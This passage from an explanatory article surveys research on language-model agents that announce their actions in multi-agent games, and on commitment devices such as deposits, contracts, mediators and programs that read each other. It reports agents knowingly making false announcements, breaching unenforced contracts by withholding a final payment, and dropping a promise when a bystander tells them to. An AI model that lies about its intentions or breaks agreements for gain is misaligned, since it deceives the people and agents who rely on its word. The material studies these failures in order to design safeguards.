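In a later experiment, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (*When Agents Lie*, 2026) let GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick make their own announcements. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action in turn, and made its final choice after seeing all the announcements. It then rated its trust in each of the others from 1 to 5, and saw its own ratings again before the next round.

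The table gives the share of announcements that agents broke when all five used the same model. The figure in brackets is the share of those broken announcements that already differed from the agent's private plan.

| Game | What each agent chooses | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | A cheap or expensive dish, when the group splits the bill | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
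| El Farol Bar | To stay at home or go to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half the group go | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | How many fish to take from a lake that collapses if the group takes too many | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Whether to volunteer, when everyone suffers if nobody does | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public Goods | How many tokens to put into a shared pool | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
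| Weakest Link | How much effort to make, when the lowest effort sets the reward | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

The rates ranged from 0% for Claude in Weakest Link to 98.6% for Llama in El Farol Bar. Each model's rate varied so much between games that it makes little sense to call any model simply honest or dishonest.

Where agents broke nearly all their announcements, they had nearly always planned to, so the announcements were false when the agents made them. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, however, GPT-5.2 planned almost none of its breaks. An agent may honestly announce that it will volunteer, then hear another agent offer and decide that it doesn't need to. Its announcement is then out of date, but the rules did not let agents revise their announcements.

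Shi and colleagues accept that a private plan is only text that the model writes and may not reflect the computation behind its choice. The prompts may also have encouraged lying by telling each agent to maximise its outcome and asking separately what it planned to do and what it would say.

Agents didn't always break their word for selfish reasons. In the Diner's Dilemma, a five-player prisoner's dilemma, the Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive dish, then nearly always ordered the cheap one, and earned an average of 2.99 points per round. The GPT agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one, and earned 2.00. Although the Llama agents cooperated almost every time, their average trust rating for one another was only 1.07 out of 5.

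The same habit didn't help the Llama agents in El Farol Bar. They nearly always announced that they would go to the bar and then stayed at home, so they earned almost nothing, although two of them could have gone and earned 10 points each. An observer could have predicted these choices almost perfectly from the agents' record, but the announcements added little because they were nearly always the same.

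Some groups became more honest as they played, but this didn't always make them more cooperative. In Public Goods, the rate at which Claude agents broke their announcements fell from 100% in the first round to 8% in the last, and their average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07. GPT agents mostly learned to announce truthfully that they would contribute nothing. Their breaking rate fell from 97% to 5%, but their average payoff slipped from 5.12 to 5.03, close to what agents earn if nobody contributes.

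### Mixed groups

When different models played the Diner's Dilemma together, a single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT agents earned 0.82 points per round, while the GPT agents earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. These gaps lasted from the first round to the last. In groups that mixed only Claude and GPT, every agent ordered the expensive dish and earned 2.00. At first they announced the cheap dish, but by the fourth round they were truthfully announcing the expensive one. Their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, although their earnings stayed at 2.00.

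Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treats announcements as binding, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk. If they are right, a team that combines models from different companies can't assume that the models all interpret announcements the same way.

The results don't fully support this explanation. In all-Llama groups, Llama broke 98% of its announcements in this game, and it ordered the cheap dish even after the others had announced the expensive one. It may lose in mixed groups because it tends to order the cheap dish whatever anyone says. Neither explanation predicts that the reported gap would reverse when two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, where the Llama agents earned 2.85 points more.

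Running the same groups without announcements would show how much of the gap comes from the messages. Shi and colleagues also suggest testing whether the mismatch persists when models are told explicitly what an announcement means. If that removed the mismatch, labelling each message as a forecast, an intention or a promise might be enough. Until someone tests this, an operator should test the mix of models it intends to use.

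### Steadier behaviour

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reports a more encouraging effect in four small models: Gemma 2 9B, Granite 3.3 8B, Falcon 3 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Pairs of agents played ten rounds of four games, including a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs match the pallet and charging-bay tables. In half the runs, each agent sent the other a short sentence before choosing.

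Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Messages also raised average payoffs in all four games, including by 0.40 points per round in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.98 in the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated rose from 42% to 72%. Agents would have no reason to cooperate in that game if they played it only once, but these agents played repeatedly and didn't know which round would be the last.

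This isn't evidence that the agents kept their word. The prompt told them not to reveal their choice of action in the message, so an agent that followed its instructions announced nothing it could keep or break. Lorè and colleagues measured how often agents changed their actions, but an agent can act consistently and still break its word. For example, the GPT-5.2 agents in the Diner's Dilemma ordered the expensive dish in every round and broke 97% of their announcements. Conversely, a robot that often changes its route keeps its word if it announces each change and then follows the new route.

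Messages made Qwen steadier but slightly harder to predict. Without messages, 91.5% of the Qwen agents switched between the two actions every round, and a partner that noticed this pattern could have predicted Qwen's next action about 94% of the time. With messages, Qwen repeated its previous action about 89% of the time. Granite alternated in a similar way, and these two models account for most of the average improvement in steadiness. Gemma and Falcon improved by only 14.5 and 8.3 percentage points, and in five combinations of model, game and setting, messages made behaviour less steady.

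The content of the messages explains only part of their effect. Lorè and colleagues replayed past decisions and replaced the partner's message with irrelevant sentences about the colour of the sky and the number of sides on a square. Compared with no message, the partner's real message reduced Qwen's expected switching by 12.9 points, and the irrelevant text reduced it by 7.4. For Falcon, the two reductions were similar, at 4.4 points for the real message and 4.8 for the irrelevant text.

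Larger models also seem to benefit from being able to talk. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini played a repeated game that ended if either side attacked. The outcomes ranked in the same order as in the charging bay. Public messages reduced the share of games that ended in conflict from 65% to 42.5%.

Chupilkin attributes the reduction in attacks to signalling and reciprocity, but the timing makes that doubtful. Agents chose their action and wrote their message at the same time, and could read each other's messages only in later rounds. Nearly all the attacks came in the first round, before any agent had read a message. Most of the reduction therefore probably came from agents knowing they would be able to talk, not from anything they said.

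### Adding an envelope and a probability

None of these experiments let agents declare an envelope or a probability. In both of Shi's experiments, each announcement named a single action, such as a dish or a number of fish, so an agent that was unsure what it would do had to sound certain.

This matters most in the Volunteer's Dilemma. A volunteer gets 0 points. Everyone else gets 1 if somebody volunteers and −5 if nobody does. If all five agents follow the same policy, the only equilibrium is for each to volunteer about 36% of the time. An agent doing this can't describe its policy honestly with a plain "yes" or "no". It would break a "yes" about 64% of the time and a "no" about 36%, even though it had no settled plan to lie about.

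A better experiment could use Public Goods, in which agents contribute between 0 and 5 tokens. An agent would first record privately how likely it was to contribute each amount. It would then declare, for example, "I will contribute 3 to 5 tokens, with 80% probability", and finally make its choice. Researchers could make three comparisons:

- how often agents kept to their 80% declarations, which measures calibration;
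- how many of the six possible amounts each envelope covered, which measures sharpness;
- how far the declared probability differed from the private one, which measures honesty.

This would take more games than Shi's repeated experiment used. It produced 1,000 announcements per model in each single-model condition, but they came from only 20 games, so they were far from independent.

Researchers should also test the receivers. In the pallet game, a receiver should go to the pallet if it thinks the other robot has more than a one-third chance of going. Researchers could vary both the stated probability and the sender's past conformance rate to see which one a model relies on, and whether it changes its choice at the one-third threshold.

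A sender can mislead with a stated probability as easily as with a claim of certainty. For example, a robot that plans to occupy the charging bay for a long time can declare a 90% chance of a short charge. The experiment should therefore include games like the aisle, where a sender gains nothing by exaggerating, and games like the charging bay, where a sender can benefit from it. If a model is well calibrated in the aisle but overstates its cooperation at the charging bay, its incentives are a more likely cause than a lack of self-knowledge.

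## Commitment devices that back a declaration

When one robot at the charging bay declares "I will take a short charge", the other has no reason to believe it. As before, each robot earns 3 if both keep their charges short and 1 if both hog the bay, while a robot that hogs it alone earns 5 and leaves the other with nothing. A commitment device can make the declaration believable by leaving the robot worse off if it breaks its word, or by making it unable to do so. Each device needs someone to observe certain facts and someone to enforce certain consequences.

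| Device | What someone must observe | What someone must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated dealings | What the other robot did before | Nothing, since each robot retaliates for itself |
| Reputation | The robot's record with others | A lasting identity, so that the robot can't shed its record |
| Deposit | Whether the robot stayed inside its envelope | The loss of the deposit |
| Contract with payments | Which robot did what | The payments |
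| Mediator | Which robots have delegated to it | The mediator's control over those robots, and its own published plan |
| Program | The other robot's code, before acting | That each robot runs the code it showed |

### Repeated dealings

Two robots that share the bay every day can punish each other. Suppose both take short charges until one hogs the bay, after which both hog it for good. The robot that hogs first gains 2 that day and loses 2 on every later day. If δ is the chance, after each day, that they will meet again, they can expect δ/(1 − δ) later days. A robot therefore keeps its word when

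$$2\times\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\ge 2$$

so δ has to be at least 50%. The robots must also not know which day will be their last. Each would hog the bay on that day, and would then have no reason to hold back the day before.

Permanent punishment works badly when honest declarations are probabilistic. If two robots each declare a short charge with 90% probability, one will overrun within about five days on average, and both will then hog the bay forever even though they were honest. It is safer to retaliate for a few days, or only when the other robot's record falls clearly below 90%.

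Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game* Diplomacy, tested retaliation in a game where seven players negotiate and then move simultaneously. When agreements were binding, agents that could agree on exact moves won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that couldn't communicate. When agreements weren't binding, agents that broke them won two or three times as often as agents that kept them. The researchers then made the honest agents retaliate against an agent that broke an agreement, by giving as much weight to reducing its chance of winning as to improving their own. Once most players did this, agents that broke agreements whenever it was to their advantage won less often than the retaliators.

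A more patient deviator did slightly better. Kramár and colleagues tuned one against six retaliators, and it kept more than 99% of its agreements. Under one of the two negotiation protocols, it first broke an agreement on turn 82 on average, in games that lasted about 101 turns, when the others could no longer do much about it. It won only 1.7% more often than the retaliators, so retaliation had removed nearly all the gain. But the others could not have foreseen the breach that mattered from its record, which is another reason to judge a record by what was at stake in each agreement.

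### Reputation

Robots that rarely meet the same partner twice have to learn from other robots' experience. A count of each robot's short charges may not be enough, because a robot that hogged the bay to punish a known hogger would look selfish when it was helping to uphold the rule. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of commitment devices, therefore tested a version of reputation that also shows how a robot's past partners had treated others.

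Reputation also depends on lasting identities. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic model of markets for AI agents, finds that reputation disciplines agents less when they can cheaply create a new identity and quickly rebuild a credible record. If the robots at the charging bay fully trust newcomers, a robot that can buy a new identity for less than 2 points has no reason to keep its word. The others could trust newcomers less, but then honest newcomers would have to wait too.

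Some of the infrastructure for commitment devices exists. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes ERC-8004, a system of blockchain registries for agents' identities, reputations and validation. The blockchain stores only links and cryptographic fingerprints, while the feedback is kept elsewhere. Anyone can use a fingerprint to check that feedback hasn't been altered, but not whether it was true.

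### A deposit on a 90% envelope

A deposit can work even between strangers who will never meet again. Suppose our robot puts down a deposit *D*, which it loses if it crosses outside its window. If it honestly declares 90%, it loses the deposit on 10% of trips. If it deliberately departs from its declaration, it loses the deposit for certain. The deliberate departure costs it an extra 0.9*D*, so the deposit deters a departure worth *g* only if

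$$0.9D>g$$

With a deposit of *D*, an honest robot loses an average of 0.1*D* per declaration. If a detour would save the robot 8 seconds, a deposit worth 10 seconds is enough to deter it, because taking the detour would add 9 seconds to its average loss. With that deposit, an honest robot loses an average of 1 second per declaration.

Honest robots lose much more when they back less certain declarations. For a 50% declaration, the deposit has to exceed 16 seconds, so an honest robot loses more than 8 seconds on average, which is more than it could gain by cheating.

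The warehouse can reduce the honest robot's losses by judging its overall record instead of each miss. Suppose the robot posts one bond of 1,000 seconds for 100 declarations and loses it only if it misses more than 17 times. An honest robot that declares 90% each time, and whose misses are independent, has a 1% chance of losing the bond, so it loses 10 seconds on average over all 100 declarations. With separate deposits, it would lose 100 seconds on average.

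The bond still deters a single departure. If the robot plans one in advance, its chance of losing the bond rises by almost 0.9 percentage points, which costs it about 8.8 seconds on average. Alternatively, the warehouse could keep charging 10 seconds per miss but credit the robot with 1 second for each declaration:

| Rule | What an honest robot pays per 100 declarations, on average | What one planned departure costs, on average |
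|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds for each miss | 100 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 1,000 seconds for more than 17 misses | 10 seconds | 8.8 seconds |
| 10 seconds for each miss, less 1 second for each declaration | 0 seconds | 9 seconds |

A robot can exploit the bond by counting its own misses. If it has missed only eight times after 95 trips, it can depart from its last five declarations without risking the bond. The credit rule prevents this, but it rewards robots for declaring wider windows than they need. A robot that declares 90% for windows it will hit 99% of the time gains 0.9 seconds per declaration, so the warehouse would also have to penalize wider windows.

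Both calculations assume that misses are independent. If an honest robot sends ten messages on each of ten trips, and misses cluster within trips as in the scoring example, it would lose the bond roughly one time in seven. The warehouse should therefore count trips instead of messages here too. It should also be careful about who receives the forfeited money, because if all of it goes to the second robot, that robot might gain by blocking the junction until the window closes.

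*Tempting the Agent* notes that higher stakes can deter deviation but also make honest operation more expensive. A small company may not be able to leave a deposit of 1,000 seconds' worth of money with every warehouse it visits.

### Contracts with payments

A contract can change what each robot earns from its choices. Suppose the two companies agree that a robot that hogs the bay while the other takes a short charge must pay it 2.5 points:

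| | Other takes a short charge | Other hogs the bay |
|---|---|---|
| Ours takes a short charge | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Ours hogs the bay | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

A short charge is now the better choice whatever the other robot does. A robot that overruns by accident pays the other, but between two equally reliable robots these payments cancel out on average. An honest robot can therefore back its declaration this way without the average loss that comes with a deposit.

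Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, studied such contracts for agents that learn by trial and error. Any agent can veto a contract before it takes effect. In one test game, agents eat apples that grow only if someone cleans a river, but no agent earns anything directly by cleaning. A contract lets one agent pay another to clean. The paper proves that if agents can see everything that happens and propose a wide enough range of contracts, rational agents will always end up with the highest possible total reward.

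The contract has to identify who deviated. If the companies can see only that the bay was occupied for too long, they don't know which robot should pay. Under the theorem, the agent that proposes the contract also gets the whole gain. At the bay, each robot earns 1 without a contract, and they earn 6 in total with one. Our robot can refuse to sign unless the other first pays it 2 points, which leaves the other with 1 and ours with 5.

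### Paying to withdraw

Sometimes both sides would prefer a contract that either can leave. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) proposes one in which either side may withdraw at any time by paying the other a penalty fixed in advance. Neither side has to give or prove a reason. Under a contract that lists exceptions instead, an agent may lie about an event that only it can observe.

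In the main example, a buyer needs a job done and a seller can do it. Each may later get a better offer from someone else. The buyer's best outside price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, so it expects to pay 50 if it waits. The seller's best outside price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 110, so it expects to earn 55. No binding price suits both, because the buyer won't pay more than 50 and the seller won't accept less than 55.

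Sandholm and Lesser set a price of 52.5, with a withdrawal penalty of 30 for the buyer and 20 for the seller. The seller decides first. If the seller stays, the buyer withdraws when its outside price is below 22.5, since it then saves more than the 30 it has to pay. This has a 22.5% chance of happening. The seller withdraws when its outside price exceeds

$$52.5+\frac{20+0.225\times 30}{0.775}=87.0$$

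If the seller ignored the buyer's options, it would withdraw at any offer above 72.5. Between 72.5 and 87, it stays in the hope that the buyer will withdraw and pay it 30. Despite this gamesmanship, both sides do better than they would without a contract:

| | No contract | Withdrawal allowed for a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's average cost | 50 | 45.8 |
| Seller's average income | 55 | 61.7 |

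If outside offers can only be so good, a high enough penalty makes withdrawal pointless, so a binding contract is a special case of one that allows withdrawal for a penalty. Sandholm and Lesser prove that a contract with lower penalties can be better for both sides than a binding one if there is some chance that the buyer will find a replacement for less than the seller expects to earn elsewhere, or that the seller will find a job that pays more than the buyer expects to pay elsewhere. When either happens, the two sides have more to gain by parting than by carrying on.

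The proof assumes that both sides know the probabilities and care only about average payoffs. Under the second assumption, *Revenue Equivalence of Leveled Commitment Contracts* (Sandholm and Zhou, 1999) shows that different withdrawal procedures give the same total benefit when the price and penalties are optimized for each.

A withdrawal penalty would have helped the robot that promised to open a gate and then met a crowd. Turning away would have saved the robot 4.2 points, while the human would have lost only 3. If the robot had to give the human 3.5 points for withdrawing, it would still turn away, and both would be better off. Their combined score would average 1.60 points across trips with and without a crowd, the same as with the 50% commitment. Unlike that commitment, the penalty protects the human even if crowds are more common than the robot thinks.

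At the junction, the penalty should rise with time. If our robot withdraws before the second robot has to choose its speed, the second robot loses nothing. If our robot withdraws after the second robot has slowed down, the second robot loses 2 seconds, and if our robot is late without withdrawing, the second robot may lose 15. Setting the penalty equal to these losses would give our robot a reason to withdraw early, and only when it gains more than the second robot loses. A binding promise is better when a withdrawal could injure someone or when nobody can estimate the harm, because a penalty set too low would let the robot withdraw even when the harm exceeds its gain.

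A commitment device can also require an agent to give notice before backing out, instead of charging it a fee. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), language-model agents facing situations such as a bank run can sign an agreement that locks in their funds. An agent can leave unilaterally, but the agreement still binds it for the rest of the round in which it announces its exit, and ends in the next round.

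### Mediators

A mediator acts on behalf of the robots that delegate to it, according to a plan everyone can read. At the charging bay, the plan could be to give both robots short charges if both delegate, and to hog the bay for a robot that delegates alone. If the other robot delegates, ours earns 3 by delegating too, 1 by hogging the bay itself and 0 by taking a short charge. If the other robot doesn't delegate, ours still can't do better than delegate. The robots need no payments and no record of each other's behaviour.

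The agents do need to trust the mediator to follow its plan. *Conditional Recall* (2025), a paper on commitment between AI agents, warns that mediators may behave strategically, for example when an auctioneer can profit from what bidders reveal. A warehouse with its own traffic controller already has a mediator, but a company whose robots compete with the warehouse's own may prefer a controller run by a third party.

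### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed that robots can cooperate even if they meet only once, provided that each can read the other's program. The idea relies on the fact that a program is a set of instructions and also a file that another program can read. At the charging bay, each company could submit this program:

- If the other program is identical to this one, take a short charge.
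- Otherwise, hog the bay.

If both companies submit this program, both robots take short charges and earn 3. If only one does, its robot hogs the bay, and the other company earns at most 1. The program gives a precise meaning to "I will take a short charge if you will". *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) finds the same program in work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

Even a harmless difference between the files, such as an extra comment, makes both robots hog the bay. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies programs that run each other instead of comparing text. One such program takes a short charge with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and takes a short charge if the other program does so in the simulation.

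When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one hits the ε case and takes a short charge. Every program above it in the chain then takes a short charge too. If ε is 10%, a robot needs nine simulations on average. A robot that always hogs the bay would earn an average of 1.4 (5 in 10% of cases and 1 in the rest), so it would still do better to cooperate. With three robots, each simulation has to run two others, and the number of simulations can grow without limit.

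A company could also show one program and run another. *Conditional Recall* notes that others may not be able to inspect code fully and that its owner can change it afterwards. Reading a language model's weights also doesn't reveal what the model will do. A receiver could check that two robots run identical models with identical instructions, but this is the brittle form of the idea.

### Four devices compared

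All these devices work in theory. Tewolde and colleagues tested how well language models use four of them: repeated dealings, reputation, mediators and contracts. The models played four games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off, including a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning.

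For mediators and contracts, the models proposed their own designs and voted on them. The environment then enforced the winning mediator's plan, or the winning contract if everyone accepted it. In the table, 0% is what the models earn if all are selfish and 100% is what they earn if all cooperate.

| Device | Average over all pairings and groups | After less successful models die out |
|---|---|---|
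| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated dealings | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, showing partners' past actions | 32% | – |
| Reputation, also showing how past partners had behaved | 23% | – |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Contracts and mediators worked best on average, though the difference between mediators and repeated dealings is within the margin of error. The last column comes from a calculation in which each model's share grows or shrinks with its earnings. This pushed out the more cooperative models when there was no device, but when there was one, it pushed out models that used it badly, such as GPT-4o, which sometimes refused to delegate to "stay unpredictable".

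Surprisingly, models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history. Extra information about past partners seems to have reduced cooperation. A warehouse that publishes its robots' records should therefore not assume that language models will use them sensibly.

The gains were also uneven. Under contracts, the Gemini version without reasoning earned 114% on this scale, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated without being paid, while Claude earned 56%. Because the environment enforced the contracts, the experiment shows that models can design and accept useful contracts but doesn't test whether they would keep them voluntarily. Every robot could also see exactly what the others did, whereas an agent that honestly declares a 90% chance of acting will sometimes not act and appear to have broken its declaration.

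### Contracts in code and in words

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the form of a contract matters. Two copies of the same model moved across a board of coloured squares, using a chip of the matching colour for each square. Each player could promise to use its own chips for some of the other's later moves. Without a contract, the six models failed to keep 32% of these promises on average, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B.

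In one version, the players negotiated a contract that a program carried out automatically. In another, the contract was in ordinary language, and a separate language model reread the negotiation before each move and decided whether the agreement covered it. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both players reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with the automatic contract and 46% with the ordinary-language contract.

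The contracts in ordinary language covered about as many squares as the automatic ones, roughly 1.3 per player, but each player needed help with two squares, so the players had to make further deals during the game. They proposed only 1.4 further deals on average under the contracts in ordinary language, compared with 3.0 under the automatic ones. When they declined a deal, they usually said that their contract already covered them. A receiver can likewise rely too heavily on a backed declaration by forgetting what it leaves out.

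The gains also depended on bargaining power. On some boards, only one player could reach the goal alone. The automatic contract raised the weaker player's score by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger player's score. When players could instead trade points, the stronger player gained an average of 7.4 points from the contract when it made a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Wyse and colleagues ran most models only once on each board, so the results for individual models are less certain than the averages.

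### When nobody enforces the contract

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol with contracts that nobody enforced. A customer paid a caterer for several weeks of meals, while ingredient prices changed and some deliveries went missing. They defined a party as compliant if its policy gave at least a 95% chance of fulfilling the contract, which resembles a probabilistic commitment.

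In the main test, each model carried out researcher-written contracts with a partner that complied until the model broke the contract. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment after the caterer had delivered everything. As caterers, Claude Opus 5 broke it in 42% of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16%. A simple program that tried to comply failed in only 3%. The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, so difficulty doesn't explain the breaches.

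A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classified 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 56% of the caterers'. One Claude caterer stopped delivering partway through because the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of finishing the job.

The gains were fairly small. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 366 per game as a customer, compared with 344 for the complying program. A deposit of 30, lost in 90% of games, would have cost it 27 on average, more than the 22 it gained. Such a deposit would be easy to administer, since anyone can check whether the customer has paid. A caterer's deposit would be harder to administer, because only the caterer knows whether its ingredients went missing.

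Breaches also fell, to between 3% and 13% of games, when the researchers told the models not to break the contract first or told them they would deal with the same partner again. The models' earnings fell too, and the caterers earned much less than the complying program. An operator that profits from its agent's breaches has little reason to add such an instruction, so receivers still need some outside enforcement.

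The models also wrote weak contracts when they negotiated for themselves. None of their contracts included a clause for missed deliveries or other surprises unless the researchers prompted the models to add one. In one highly uncertain setting, only three of the nine model pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides. Binding the models to these contracts would have enforced some bad deals.

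### Threats and races to commit first

A device that makes a promise believable can also make a threat believable. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome the players can reach by choosing their actions independently, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself however the others act. At the charging bay, that minimum is 1. Two programs could therefore sustain an arrangement in which our robot hogs the bay half the time and the other always takes a short charge, which earns ours 4 on average and the other 1.5. Our program backs this arrangement with a threat to hog the bay every time if the other company submits a fairer program.

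Without a commitment device, our robot might back down from a threat once the other company had refused, but it can't if a program carries out the threat automatically. The warehouse can limit such threats by enforcing only commitments that the receiver has accepted, as Christoffersen and colleagues do with contracts. It can also cap penalties at the harm caused by breaking a commitment. These rules won't stop a company from demanding an unfair contract, since the other side may accept one rather than get nothing.

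Commitments can also lead to a race. Suppose each robot at the junction earns 3 if it crosses first and 1 if it gives way, and a collision costs each of them 20. A robot that commits to crossing, and can no longer brake, forces the other to give way. If the other robot makes the same commitment before either message arrives, they collide. When the chance of this is *p*, committing is better than giving way if

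$$3(1-p)-20p>1$$

which holds as long as *p* is below about 9%. Each robot therefore has a reason to commit earlier, when it knows less about the traffic. The contract example creates a similar race, because the company that proposes the contract takes all the gain.

*Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) finds that the first mover's advantage disappears in its model if the other player's view of the move is even slightly unreliable. A player that already expects one move can treat a signal of another as an error, so the first mover can't gain by making an unexpected move. But a robot that wrongly expects its message to get through may still commit, and the other robot may then drive into it.

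Conditional commitments avoid the collision. Each robot could commit to crossing unless the other has already reserved the junction, which works as long as both see the same list of reservations. To avoid rewarding speed, the warehouse could also collect requests for one second and then choose between them at random. Programs that cooperate only with cooperative programs offer the same protection at the charging bay, since neither company has to commit first.

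Tewolde and colleagues warn that commitment devices can also support collusion. For example, two companies could make and honor a contract that keeps a third company's robots out of the charging bay.

### Plans that are out of date

A binding plan can also become wrong before the robot carries it out. If a person steps into the junction, our robot has to stop, even if it breaks its promise and loses its deposit. A device that physically removed the robot's ability to brake would make its declaration very believable, but it would be very dangerous. Safety stops should therefore override every commitment.

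For less urgent changes, the robot can pay to withdraw or ask the receiver to release it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested how language models handle such releases in simulated workplace chats. Smaller models kept a promise even after the person owed it had released them. Larger models, and ones that reasoned first, dropped a promise when anyone directly told them to. Nearly all the models also obeyed a bystander who reinstated a promise.

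A rival could exploit this by telling our robot that it no longer needs to keep the junction clear. The paper proposes that only someone with standing, such as the person owed the promise, should be able to release the agent from it, regardless of rank. An agent can apply this rule by keeping its own list of what it has promised, to whom, and whether that person has released it.

A commitment device can't give an agent an ability it lacks. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines language-model agents that promise things their tools don't allow. If a robot without a radio promises to warn the others about every delay, a deposit will compensate them after the first missed warning, but the robot still won't be able to send warnings. The operator should check that the robot can keep a commitment before letting it put down a deposit.
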